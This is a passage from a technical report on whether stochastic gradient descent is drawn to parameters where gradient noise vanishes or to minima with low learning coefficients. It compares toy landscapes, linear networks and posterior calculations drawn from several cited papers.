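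The entire outward push of 2/π comes from the rare inputs that activate only one neuron. These inputs fill two thin wedges of the disk, and a single one changes the separation by an amount of order η/B, which can be far larger than δ.

At each step, the probability of drawing an input from the wedges is about Bδ/π. Until SGD draws one, the angle shrinks by a factor of about e^(−κη) per step. Adding up the probabilities over all future steps gives an expected total of

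Bδ/(πκη)

such inputs. Zhao and colleagues call Bδ/η the disagreement budget. In the earlier simulation, where four SGD runs stayed trapped, the first task had a length of τ = 400 and left an angle of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The expected number of separating inputs in the whole of the second task was then only about 0.002.

To test the prediction, they trained networks from 64 starting points on the first task with SGD, then continued from the same weights with either gradient descent or SGD. The table shows how many reached a loss of 0.4 on the second task within 200 units of time, or 200,000 steps.

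| Length of first task, τ | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 64 | 59 |
| 300 | 64 | 20 |
| 400 | 64 | 7 |

The remaining SGD runs did not recover in longer simulations, although they should have if noise only delayed learning. With an initial angle of 0.0001, batches of 16 and η = 0.01, 63% of runs had recovered by step 20,000, and no more had recovered by step 45,000. Larger batches helped more than longer training, because a large batch drawn early samples the wedges before they shrink. At the same angle and learning rate, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8% to 94%.

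Smaller steps also help when the angle is fixed. Halving η doubles the disagreement budget, because SGD draws twice as many batches before the angle shrinks by a given factor. However, longer training on the first task reduces the angle exponentially, so a modest increase in τ cancels a large reduction in η. In the simulations, half the runs recovered at τ = 242 when η was 0.004, and at only τ = 295 when η was 0.00025. The trap in the theorem of Zhao and colleagues therefore persists for ever smaller steps as long as τ grows like a large enough multiple of log(1/η).

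In stochastic collapse, the curvature and noise at the invariant set determine whether SGD stays nearby. In this trap, the outcome depends on the angle between the neurons. SGD usually separates them if the angle is well above η/B and usually fails if it is far below. Tests based on the local coefficients ignore the angle and so give the wrong result. For almost any fixed input, a small enough angle leaves both neurons active or both inactive, so a test based on the average response to fixed inputs predicts that SGD will always stay, even with very small steps. A test based on the curvature of the average loss instead predicts that SGD will always leave.

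The theorem covers only two neurons and a set of starting weights that has a probability of about 1% under a standard Gaussian initialization. In a wider network, other neurons might learn the second task even if these two stayed together. The trap also depends on weight decay during the second task. Without weight decay, the angle shrinks much more slowly, and runs keep recovering as training goes on.

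In the two-neuron model, SGD usually recovers if a little added noise pushes the neurons apart. Zhao and colleagues started runs at an angle of 0.00001 and tested the effect of adding Gaussian noise to the weights after every step. Without added noise, 4% of runs recovered within 100,000 steps. With independent noise for each neuron, on a scale of one millionth, 89% did. When both neurons received the same noise, only 5% recovered, because that noise did not directly push them apart.

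## Vanishing noise or low learning coefficient: loss functions that tell them apart

A set of parameters on which the gradient noise vanishes is often degenerate too. The invariant sets that Chen and colleagues studied correspond to smaller subnetworks, which leave some weights free to change without affecting the output. If SGD collapses onto such a set, that is evidence both that SGD goes where the noise vanishes and that it goes where the learning coefficient is low.

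The smallest example is the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, trained on labels that are pure noise. The best output is zero, so the loss is w₁²w₂² plus a constant, and every point on either axis is a minimum. The posterior mildly favors the origin, where the multiplicity is 2 instead of 1. The gradient on any one example is proportional to (w₂, w₁), so the origin is also the only minimum where the SGD noise vanishes. SGD drifts to the origin, but we can't tell from this whether the vanishing noise or the higher multiplicity mattered.

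A better test compares minima with equal loss, because the learning coefficient ranks minima only when their losses are equal. Collapse onto a point with higher loss therefore does not help. The noise must be known and must favor a different outcome from the learning coefficient. The minima could all be free of noise but have different learning coefficients, or they could have the same coefficient but different amounts of noise.

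### Two valleys

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, built loss functions of the first kind. Their models have the form f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs x and labels y are independent standard normal variables, so there is nothing to learn and the best output is zero. With squared error, the average loss is Q(w)² plus a constant. The gradient on one example is

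2(Qx² − xy)∇Q.

At a minimum, Q = 0 and only the term −2xy∇Q is left. It averages to zero but differs between examples, so the noise there is proportional to ∇Q.

The first landscape uses Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁. The loss is zero along the line w₁ = 0, which forms a valley. On this line ∇Q = (w₂², 0), so except at the origin, SGD keeps pushing w₁ off the line and the average gradient brings it back. While w₁ is off the line, the loss also slopes toward the origin. Corlouer and Macé describe the resulting path as a zigzag. They started 1,000 runs at random points, and the runs moved slowly along the valley toward the origin but did not reach it in 5,000 steps.

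The speed of this drift follows from the model, although Corlouer and Macé do not calculate it. Near the line, w₁ fluctuates with a variance of about η/B. The average slope in the w₂ direction is 4w₂³w₁², so w₂ falls by about

4η²w₂³/B

per step. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, a run that starts at w₂ = 1 reaches 0.91 after 5,000 steps and 0.5 after about 75,000. Getting from 0.5 to 0.25 takes another 300,000. The estimate holds until w₂ is about as small as the fluctuations in w₁, which are around 0.02.

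The second landscape uses Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁². The minima form the same line, but now w₁² is a factor of Q, so ∇Q is zero everywhere on the line and no batch can move SGD from any point on it. Corlouer and Macé ran SGD 1,000 times with η = 0.01 and B = 20. The runs approached the line and then stopped, and after 5,000 steps they were still spread out along it.

Runs near the line but not on it can still move slightly. At w₂ = 1, the gradient brings w₁ to about 0.05 in 5,000 steps. From there, the average movement toward the origin is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per step, roughly 80 times smaller than in the first landscape, and it keeps shrinking in proportion to w₁⁴.

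### The learning coefficients of the valleys

Corlouer and Macé conclude that SGD can get stuck at a minimum that is not the most degenerate. To compare minima, they use a shortcut for losses of the form w₁^(2k₁)w₂^(2k₂), taking λ to be the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂. This is twice the standard value. The formula also does not apply at the origin of either landscape, because w₁² + w₂² is not a product of powers.

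We calculate the standard values of the learning coefficient, λ, here using polar coordinates. Let r be the distance from the origin and let u = w₁/r, which is zero on the line. The first loss becomes r⁶u². Near the line, a small patch has area proportional to r dr du. The factor r raises the candidate value for r from 1/6 to 2/6, and the candidate for u is 1/2. The learning coefficient at the origin is the smaller value, 1/3. On the rest of the line only u matters, so λ = 1/2.

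The second loss is r⁸u⁴. The candidates for λ at the origin are 2/8 and 1/4, which are equal, so λ = 1/4 both there and on the rest of the line. The origin differs only in having multiplicity 2. This loss is therefore not an example of SGD stopping at a minimum when it could have reached one with a lower learning coefficient.

A small change produces a landscape that does. Take

Q = (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁².

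The loss is now r¹²u⁴, which gives λ = 2/12 = 1/6 at the origin and 1/4 on the rest of the line. Since Q still has the factor w₁², ∇Q is zero everywhere on the line and SGD freezes there as before.

| Q | λ on the line | λ at the origin | Noise on the line | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)w₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | Yes, except at the origin | Drifts to the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² | 1/4 | 1/4, with m = 2 | None | Freezes on the line |
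| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/4 | 1/6 | None | Freezes on the line |

The posterior concentrates at the origin in all three landscapes, but at different speeds. The share of its weight away from the origin falls like n^(−1/6) in the first landscape and n^(−1/12) in the third, where the exponents are the differences in λ. In the second it falls only like 1/log n. The next table, also calculated for this report, gives the share of the posterior within a distance of ½ from the origin, for a flat prior on the disk of radius 1. Without data the share would be 25%.

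| Examples | (w₁² + w₂²)w₁ | (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² | (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85% | 64% | 62% |
| 1 million | 94% | 73% | 80% |
| 1 trillion | 99% | 84% | 94% |

At 5,000 examples, the sample size Corlouer and Macé used for their comparison, the posterior behaves much the same in the second and third landscapes. The difference in λ shows up in the posterior only with far more data, and it doesn't affect SGD at any sample size. Langevin noise would move the parameters along the line to the origin even in the second landscape, since *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* derives a similar pull where only the multiplicity differs.

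### Stuck or drawn

The first landscape does not separate the two explanations, because the origin has both the lowest λ and no noise. It does count against the view that noise only delays learning, because SGD keeps moving after it reaches the line, whereas gradient descent stops there.

The third landscape distinguishes vanishing noise from a low learning coefficient. SGD stays on the line, but it would move to the origin if it favored low learning coefficients. However, this only shows that SGD can get stuck where the noise vanishes. Gradient descent would also end on the line, so SGD could have reached it without the noise drawing it there.

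Noise weakly pulls the parameters toward the frozen line. Close to the line in the second landscape, each step multiplies w₁ by about 1 + 4ηw₂²z, where z is the batch average of xy. This factor is as likely to be above 1 as below it, but its logarithm is negative on average, so w₁ typically shrinks. At w₂ = 1 and the published settings, the noise alone would take about 58,000 steps to shrink w₁ tenfold. In runs of 5,000 steps, the slope of the loss therefore causes nearly all of the change in w₁.

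Corlouer and Macé explain the freezing by noting that, in their models, the noise covariance at a minimum is proportional to the Hessian. Directions with no curvature, which they call sticky, therefore have no noise. This is correct, but it concerns only second derivatives, so it does not distinguish the losses w⁴ and w⁶, which both have no noise at the minimum but have learning coefficients of 1/4 and 1/6. Directions without curvature are also not always sticky. In the first landscape, the line is flat, yet SGD moves along it with the help of noise in the other direction.

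### Minima separated by a barrier

Corlouer and Macé also tested two losses with a single parameter. The first is

(w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴,

which has an ordinary minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀. They ran SGD 10,000 times for 500 steps, with w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20. Almost every run that began near the ordinary minimum crossed the barrier to the degenerate one, and the share left behind fell exponentially.

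This agrees with the posterior, but the ordinary minimum may have been too steep for the learning rate η. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η. At −w₀ the curvature of the loss is 2(2w₀)⁴, which passes that limit at w₀ = 1.58 when η = 0.01. Corlouer and Macé report that runs escaped when w₀ was above about 1.6. They also found that the steepness of the minimum mattered more than the height of the barrier, and that batch size had little effect. These results fit instability better than a preference for degenerate minima.

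The other loss is (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, with λ = 1/6 at w₀ and 1/4 at −w₀. The noise vanishes at both minima, and no run left −w₀, the less degenerate one. More runs finished at w₀, but this is because its basin is wider and more runs started there.

This is weaker evidence than the frozen valley because there are barriers to cross. Even with Langevin noise, which favors w₀ in the long run, crossing can take extremely long. According to *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, the average crossing time grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the temperature T. Degeneracy lengthens it further. For one parameter, leaving a minimum with λ = 1/4 takes longer than leaving one with λ = 1/2 by a factor of order T^(−1/4). The formula does not cover noise that varies with the parameters, as SGD's does. A short experiment can't distinguish a run that is slow to leave from one that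 never will. The valleys have no barrier, so only the lack of noise holds SGD back there.

### Equal learning coefficients, unequal noise

The converse test holds the learning coefficient fixed and varies the noise. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, a two-layer linear network trained to copy its input, with random errors in the labels. In one dimension the network computes f(x) = abx and the labels are y = x + ε, where x and ε are standard normal. The global minima form the hyperbola ab = 1, and λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point on it.

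If the prior is flat, the posterior does not favor any of these solutions. Multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by the same constant changes neither the loss nor any area in parameter space. The stretch of the curve from a = 1 to a = 2 therefore has the same posterior weight as the stretch from a = 10 to a = 20.

SGD does have a favorite. In the experiments by Arditi and colleagues, with η = 0.01 and one example per step, runs fell quickly onto the hyperbola and then drifted along it to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1. A short calculation shows why. Let e = y − abx be the error on one example. The step is

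a ← a + 2ηexb,

b ← b + 2ηexa.

Squaring both and subtracting, the terms of order η cancel, which leaves

a² − b² ← (a² − b²)(1 − 4η²e²x²).

For small η, almost every example brings a² and b² closer together. On the hyperbola, e is just the label noise and e²x² averages 1, so at η = 0.01 the difference a² − b² shrinks by about 0.04% per step, or tenfold in about 5,800 steps. Gradient descent instead averages ex over the data before taking a step. This average is zero on the hyperbola, so gradient descent stays in place there.

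The drift is of order η², as in earlier work on label noise. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) credits Blanc et al. and Damian et al. with showing that label noise moves SGD toward flat minima at a rate proportional to the squared step size and the noise variance. It also calculates that finite steps speed up this movement in a two-factor model.

Arditi and colleagues describe the drift with what they call the entropic loss,

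L(w) + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ_batch(w)‖²,

where ℓ_batch is the loss on a random batch. The second term corrects for the fact that SGD takes finite steps. Where every example set has the same average loss and the full gradient is zero, only the noise contributes to it, and SGD should move toward less noise. On the hyperbola the term is (η/B)(a² + b²), which is smallest at a = b = ±1.

The same term accounts for how SGD behaves in the valleys. On the line in the first landscape it equals (η/B)w₂⁴, and its slope gives the drift of 4η²w₂³/B per step. In the other two landscapes the term is zero along the whole line, so SGD does not move, even though λ is lower at the origin of the third landscape.

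### When noise favors sharper solutions

With several outputs, the solution with the least gradient noise depends on how the label noise varies across them. Arditi and colleagues prove that if the noise has the same strength in every output, the entropic term favors first layers that preserve lengths, such as rotations. If the strengths differ, the first layer stretches each direction in proportion to the fourth root of the noise variance, and the second layer undoes the stretch. An output with 16 times the noise variance of another is stretched twice as much. In networks with 16 inputs and outputs, the trained weights closely followed this rule. Weight decay moved the stretching factors closer to one but did not make them equal.

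The result can be a sharper minimum than necessary. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measure sharpness by the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. They assume that SGD minimizes the gradient noise among solutions with equal loss, and solve for the resulting sharpness of deep linear networks. For a two-layer network that learns to copy two inputs, with noise variances of 1 and 100 in the two outputs, their formula gives a sharpness 2.3 times the lowest possible. With equal noise variances, SGD selects the flattest solution.

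Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers, when the label noise was less even. In a linear network, the sharpness stopped rising when they switched from SGD to gradient descent on all the data. The learning coefficient cannot explain which solution SGD reaches in the copying network, because the coefficient is the same at every solution.

A theorem by Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, covers a wide class of such models, those in which a continuous rescaling of the weights, such as multiplying one layer and dividing the next, leaves the loss on every example unchanged. In these models, gradient descent with very small steps conserves a quantity like a² − b², so its end point depends on where it started. Gradient noise changes that quantity. Except in special cases,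 such as solutions that fit every example perfectly, each family of rescaled weights has exactly one point where the effects of the noise balance, and SGD moves toward it. In a matrix factorization experiment, SGD ended close to the predicted point, while gradient descent from the same start ended with weights an order of magnitude away.

All the points in one of these families have the same λ and m, since an invertible linear map takes one to another without changing the loss. A difference in learning coefficient therefore can't cause the movement. But the balance point need not be free of noise. At a = b = 1 in the copying problem, the label noise still moves both weights, and the point is not an invariant set. SGD goes to the solution on the curve with the least noise, which is a broader tendency than collapse onto places where noise vanishes. Some symmetries have no finite balance point.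 If multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, noise makes them grow without limit.

### Drawn to a point without noise

Arditi and colleagues also changed the copying network so that one of its solutions has no noise. Each layer now adds a correction to its input, given by a product of two weight matrices. If all the weights are zero, the layers pass their input along unchanged, which is the right answer. The gradient there is zero on every example, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor.

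In one dimension the network computes

f(x) = (1 + a₂b₂)(1 + a₁b₁)x.

We calculate that the learning coefficient λ is the same at the zero solution as at every other solution. Near zero, the excess loss is approximately (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)², which is r⁴ times the square of a function of direction, where r is the distance from zero. The volume element contains r³, so the candidates for λ are 4/4 and 1/2. The smaller gives λ = 1/2, with multiplicity m = 1. At any other solution, the gradient of f is nonzero, which again gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

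Neither number implies that the posterior will concentrate at zero as the data grow. Yet when Arditi and colleagues used SGD to train networks with 16 inputs from nonzero solutions, with η = 0.02, B = 64 and no weight decay, the corrections shrank toward zero in all six runs. This happened whether or not the label noise was even. In networks with ordinary weights that started from the same corrections, the corrections stayed away from zero. In a network with ReLU activations in its corrections, they also shrank toward zero.

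This is the strongest of these cases for the view that SGD is drawn to vanishing noise, because the solutions have equal loss and equal learning coefficients, and the runs began away from the noise-free point. However, the entropic loss includes only the first correction for finite steps, and Arditi and colleagues say they do not yet know when minimizing this loss predicts what SGD will do. Their predictions for the ordinary weights were less accurate when the inputs and the label noise varied along different axes.

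### One-way jumps in rank

A different kind of evidence comes from transitions that SGD makes in only one direction. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, study linear networks with at least three layers that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. A penalty on the squared weights keeps the weights small. The penalized loss has local minima of different ranks, where rank is the number of independent directions the network uses.

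Wang and Jacot prove that, for a small enough penalty and learning rate, SGD can jump from a higher rank to a lower one but never back. Each step uses one known entry of the matrix. If every entry drawn during a long stretch comes from the same few columns, the penalty shrinks the weights for the other columns until they are nearly zero. The penalty then always shrinks those weights faster than fitting the data can grow them, whichever entries are drawn next.

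Langevin noise acts in every direction, so it can raise the rank as well as lower it. But under SGD, the theorem implies that the network eventually has a rank of at most one, even if the true matrix has a higher rank and the fit becomes poor.

The theorem's lower bound on the chance of a jump is tiny because it relies on SGD drawing from a single column for many steps in a row. For a matrix with two columns, a penalty of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the run has to last on the order of 50 steps, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. In an experiment with these settings, a three-layer network jumped from rank two to rank one after about 2,000 steps, so there must be more likely ways to jump. The learning rate was also far above what the theorem allows. In a harder version of the task, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps and none of the five three-layer networks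 did.

The proof is good evidence that SGD gets stuck where noise is nearly zero in the directions that lead out. It is weaker evidence that noise draws SGD there, because the penalty pulls it inward. The minima also differ in loss, so the proof does not cleanly test vanishing noise against a low learning coefficient.

Even the direction of the change in λ depends on how one treats the penalty. If the penalty is part of the loss, higher-rank minima are more degenerate, because rotating the hidden layers produces a larger family of equivalent solutions. For a 2 × 2 matrix and three layers with a hidden width of 100, λ is 98 lower at rank two than at rank one, if these rotations are the only flat directions. In this case, SGD's jumps to lower rank raise λ. If the penalty is instead a fixed prior, λ does not depend on it, and a lower-rank solution is at least as degenerate as the equally good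 higher-rank solutions next to it.

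## Whether a different sample size, temperature or prior would make the posterior agree

The number of examples, the temperature and the prior all affect which regions the posterior favors, so changing them might make it agree with SGD. The comparisons so far have hardly varied them.

### Sample size

With few examples, a Bayesian may also prefer a network without a weak neuron, because the neuron adds a parameter. The following illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, shows how much data it takes before the posterior favors keeping the neuron.

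Suppose that the inputs x and the errors in the labels y both have variance one, and let s be the slope of the best-fitting line through the data. One model has no neuron and always predicts zero. The other has an active neuron that can learn any slope. Both have a prior probability of one half. (Deletion has to count as a separate model, because inside the larger model the dead neuron has probability zero.) If the errors are Gaussian, fitting the signal lowers minus the log-likelihood by ns²/2. By the free energy expansion with λ = 1/2, the extra parameter costs about (log n)/2. The posterior therefore keeps the neuron if

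s > √(log n / n).

SGD with label noise keeps the neuron if the signal s is greater than ηζ²/2, which is 0.05 for η = 0.1 and ζ = 1. The last column of the table gives the posterior odds for s = 0.04, where SGD discards the neuron at this learning rate.

| Examples | Posterior threshold | SGD threshold | Odds on keeping a signal of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 9 to 1 against |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.05 | 14 to 1 against |
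| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 30 to 1 in favor |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 0.05 | 10³⁴⁴ to 1 in favor |

The posterior is stricter than SGD until about 3,200 examples, where the thresholds cross and SGD starts to discard signals that the posterior keeps. With little data, SGD may keep too much. Even if the labels are pure noise, the slope s varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 100 examples, it exceeds SGD's threshold 62% of the time and the posterior's only 3% of the time.

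With a standard normal prior on the slope, the formula is almost exact. A prior ten times as wide raises the threshold from 0.21 to 0.30 at 100 examples, but only from 0.0037 to 0.0043 at a million.

Choosing the right sample size for each learning rate would make the thresholds equal, but this takes 3,200 examples at η = 0.1 and about 530,000 at η = 0.01. Even then the predictions would differ, because SGD also weakens the signals it keeps. In the teacher-student model with η = 0.1, SGD learns an average strength of 0.01 for a signal whose true strength is 0.06. With 3,200 examples, the posterior favors keeping this signal by about 6 to 1, and averaging the predictions of the models with and without it, weighted by these odds, gives a strength of 0.05.

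### Temperature

SGD can end up exactly at a local maximum of the loss L, so for the tempered posterior, e^(−L/T) with a flat prior, to agree, some temperature T would have to make it put all its probability there.

No choice of sample size, temperature or prior makes the posterior agree with SGD. At any positive, finite T, the posterior density at the loss maximum is finite, so the probability of being within a distance ε of the maximum goes to zero as ε does, whereas for a point mass there it would be one at every ε. The density is also lower at the maximum than at the points around it. Lowering T moves probability toward the minima, and raising T only flattens the density.

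In the double well with μ = 1, the posterior probability of being within 0.01 of the local maximum is highest at T ≈ 1.06, where it is 0.5%. Since T corresponds to 1/n, this is the posterior with about one example. SGD with ζ² = 1.5 spends 22% of its time that close to the maximum. A negative temperature would favor high loss, but the loss in the double well grows without limit, so the parameter would diverge instead of staying near the maximum.

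A temperature that varies across parameter space could bring the posterior closer to SGD than a single temperature can. The quantity D(w) = ηC(w)/(2B) acts as a local temperature for SGD, and it is zero wherever the noise vanishes. This is one reason *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* concludes that simple thermal relaxation is generally a poor description of neural network training.

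### A prior made of gradient noise

In terms of D, the long-run density for one parameter given earlier is

p(w) ∝ (1/D(w)) exp(−∫ L′(w)/D(w) dw).

This has the form of a posterior, with 1/D as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. In the double well, D = ζ²θ²/2. The prior is then proportional to 1/θ², and the likelihood to

|θ|^(2μ/ζ²) exp(−θ²/ζ²).

At every noise level, this likelihood peaks at the two minima and is zero at the maximum. The pull toward the maximum comes entirely from the prior, which is infinite there.

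The prior also has infinite total weight around zero. Statisticians use such priors as long as the posterior's total weight is finite. Here it is finite only below the collapse threshold, ζ² = 2μ, where the likelihood falls to zero fast enough near the maximum.

Excluding a small interval around zero makes the density finite, but the result depends on the size of the interval. For μ = 1 and ζ² = 2.5, the probability within 0.01 of the maximum is 49% when the excluded interval is |θ| < 10⁻³. It rises to 90% with a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ and 99.4% with a cutoff of 10⁻¹². SGD has no such cutoff, apart from the limits of computer arithmetic.

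An infinite prior can be harmless, because the noise also vanishes at a perfect fit. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type Part II*, studies a model in which the noise variance is proportional to the loss. The long-run density is a negative power of the loss. When the learning rate is below a threshold, the integral of this density is infinite, and any long-run distribution lies entirely on the global minima. In the double well, by contrast, collapse occurs only if the noise is above a threshold.

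Fresh label noise changes where the prior is infinite. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* points out that this noise keeps the gradients noisy even at a perfect fit. It does not move a dead neuron, however. The same network can therefore have an infinite prior at the right answer when trained without label noise, but only at dead neurons when trained with it. An ordinary prior describes what someone believes before seeing the data, so it would not depend on the training procedure.

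The formula is also an approximation. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* derives a correction for finite steps, which replaces C with C + (L′)² when the batch size is one. In the two-outcome model, this correction increases the noise variance by 0.2% when a = −0.1 but by 69% when a = −10, so the formula is unreliable at steep maxima. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) also warns that discrete SGD need not have the same long-run distribution as Langevin dynamics, and it carries results from one to the other only under an extra assumption.

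### A loss made of gradient noise

The other option is to keep the prior flat and change the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, define an effective potential Φ by writing SGD's long-run density as

p(w) ∝ e^(−Φ(w)/T), with T = η/(2B).

Φ provably equals the training loss only if the noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction. Otherwise, SGD performs Bayesian inference with a flat prior, but for a different loss from the one whose gradients it uses.

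Chaudhari and Soatto state that Φ depends only on the network and the data. With one parameter, however, their own equation gives

Φ(w) = ∫ L′(w)/C(w) dw + (η/2B) log C(w),

and the second term depends on the learning rate and batch size. In the double well with C = θ², so that ζ² = η/B, this becomes

Φ(θ) = θ²/2 − (μ − η/B) log|θ|.

Φ at zero switches from plus infinity to minus infinity as η/B passes μ, so changing the batch size can turn zero from the least likely point into the most likely one.

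The theory also assumes exactly one long-run distribution, but the double well has several even when the noise is weak. A run that starts at zero stays there, and in the continuous model a run that starts on one side never crosses to the other. Chaudhari and Soatto's main theorem is that SGD steadily reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its current distribution and its long-run one. But if the long-run distribution is a point mass, as it is above the collapse threshold, that divergence stays infinite until SGD reaches that point exactly.

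A change of coordinates gives the double well an exact Bayesian description. For positive θ, let z = log θ. Then

dz = (μ − ζ²/2 − e^(2z)) dt + ζ dW.

The noise now has constant size, so this is ordinary Langevin dynamics with temperature ζ²/2 and the loss

V(z) = ½e^(2z) − (μ − ζ²/2)z.

The prior is flat in log θ, and the maximum at θ = 0 has moved to z = −∞. Above the collapse threshold, V has no minimum and keeps decreasing as z → −∞, so z never settles. The difference comes from the Itô term, −ζ²/2, which has no counterpart in the original loss.

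With several parameters, two processes may have the same density and still move differently. Chaudhari and Soatto show that uneven noise can make SGD circulate through parameter space even after its distribution has stopped changing. In their two-dimensional double-well example, adding a strong rotation makes the parameters circle a saddle without changing the long-run density. But the force there is not the gradient of any loss, so the example does not prove that SGD on a real loss would circle a saddle.

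### Large deviations and vanishing noise

A more general theory starts from the discrete steps of SGD and does not need a formula for the density. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler et al., 2024) estimates how likely SGD is to follow a given path, including one that climbs against the gradient. For small η, the probability is about e^(−S/η), where S is called the action of the path. The paths with the smallest action between critical points determine an energy E for each critical point, or for each connected set of them. In the long run, SGD's probability of being near a critical point is roughly proportional to e^(−E/η).

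If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere and in every direction, E is 2L/σ² up to a constant, which is the Langevin result with T = ησ²/2. If the noise varies, a minimum with higher loss can have lower energy. Suppose the barrier between two minima rises 1 above minimum A and 0.5 above minimum B, and the noise variance is 1 around A and 0.25 around B. The energy needed to leave a minimum is twice the barrier height divided by the variance, which gives 2 for A and 4 for B. At η = 0.1, SGD is then about e²⁰, or 500 million, times as likely to be at B as at A, even though B has the higher loss. *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions* (Malick, 2026) uses a similar example.

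Azizian and colleagues also prove that, for small enough η, SGD is exponentially less likely to be near any given saddle or local maximum than near some local minimum. This doesn't rule out collapse to the maximum of the double well or to the dead neuron, because the proof assumes that the noise covariance is positive definite at every parameter, meaning there is noise in every direction, and both points violate this condition. The weaker assumptions in the paper's appendix still include it, as does Malick's talk. The theory also assumes that every transition cost is finite, which is false for transitions out of an invariant set.

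Many ordinary networks violate the condition too. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) notes that with N training examples the noise covariance has rank at most N − 1, so a network with at least N weights always has directions without noise. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) gives batch training with weight decay as an example that meets its assumptions, but this can be true only if there are more training examples than weights.

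Barbieri and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the growth and smoothness of the loss and the noise, at least one long-run distribution exists even if some directions lack noise. Their proof that it is unique requires adding Gaussian noise to every step. Without the added noise, the distribution may have no density. For example, in a quadratic bowl with noise in only some directions, it can be a Gaussian in those directions and a point mass in the rest.

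Adding noise would satisfy the condition on the covariance, but it would not keep SGD away from the maximum at a fixed learning rate. In the double well with μ = 1 and ζ² = 2.5, adding independent noise of size 10⁻⁶ everywhere makes the density finite and integrable, but SGD still spends about 92% of its time within 0.01 of the maximum. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when η is small enough. Lowering η also lowers ζ², which eventually ends the collapse.

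SGD can also take far more steps to reach its long-run behavior than any training run allows. Azizian and colleagues (2025) show that the expected number of steps to reach a global minimum grows like e^(E/η), where E now measures the difficulty of reaching it from the starting point. With E = 1, this is about 22,000 steps at η = 0.1 and 485 million at η = 0.05.

### What remains of the Bayesian account

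Any positive density p is a posterior under the prior p·e^(nL), so the Bayesian form of SGD's density is uninformative by itself. It is useful for prediction only if the prior stays the same when the training settings change.

In the double well, no fixed prior on θ makes the posterior under the original loss agree with SGD, even if the temperature can change with the learning rate. For μ = 1, SGD's density near the loss maximum is proportional to θ² when ζ² = 0.5 and to |θ|^(−0.67) when ζ² = 1.5. The ratio of the first density to the second goes to zero at the maximum. Two posteriors with the same prior but temperatures T₁ and T₂ have a ratio proportional to e^(L/T₂ − L/T₁), which stays positive there because the loss is finite.

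A fixed prior can make the posterior agree with SGD if the loss also changes. With 1/C as the prior and ∫ L′/C as the loss, only the temperature η/(2B) depends on the learning rate and batch size. This is the strongest argument for calling SGD Bayesian at high noise, but it holds only below the collapse threshold and, in general, only with one parameter. With more parameters, as Chaudhari and Soatto explain, C⁻¹∇L may not be the gradient of any function.

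This version also breaks the link to the learning coefficient of the original loss. A prior proportional to |w|^p changes the learning coefficient λ of the loss w² from 1/2 to (p + 1)/2. With p = −1/2, λ is 1/4, the same as for the flatter loss w⁴ with a flat prior. If the noise is proportional to the distance from the minimum, the factor 1/C gives p = −2, so the volume is infinite at every loss tolerance and λ does not exist. To use λ to predict how SGD behaves at high noise, researchers would have to calculate it from a prior and a loss that both include the gradient noise, rather than from the training loss.

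## What trained networks show

In the small models, we can calculate both what SGD does and how strongly the posterior disfavors the result. Nobody can do this exactly for a network with millions of weights, so most of the evidence comes from counting neurons after training. To match the toy cases, an experiment would have to show that gradient noise removed or merged neurons and that the network fits its data worse as a result. Several experiments support the claim that noise removes or merges neurons, although weight decay makes most of them hard to interpret. There is much less evidence that this worsens the fit.

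### Counting lost neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two networks trained to classify small photographs, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They replaced ReLU with the smooth activation function GELU because ReLU's extra symmetries could create further invariant sets and make the results harder to interpret.

They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in its layer. They counted two of the remaining neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was less than 10% of their norms. Two unrelated neurons of equal size would be about 140% of their norm apart, because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so neurons would hardly ever pass this test by chance. (The paper also gives the threshold as 0.1 on a scale of squared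 distances, which would allow a gap of about 32%.)

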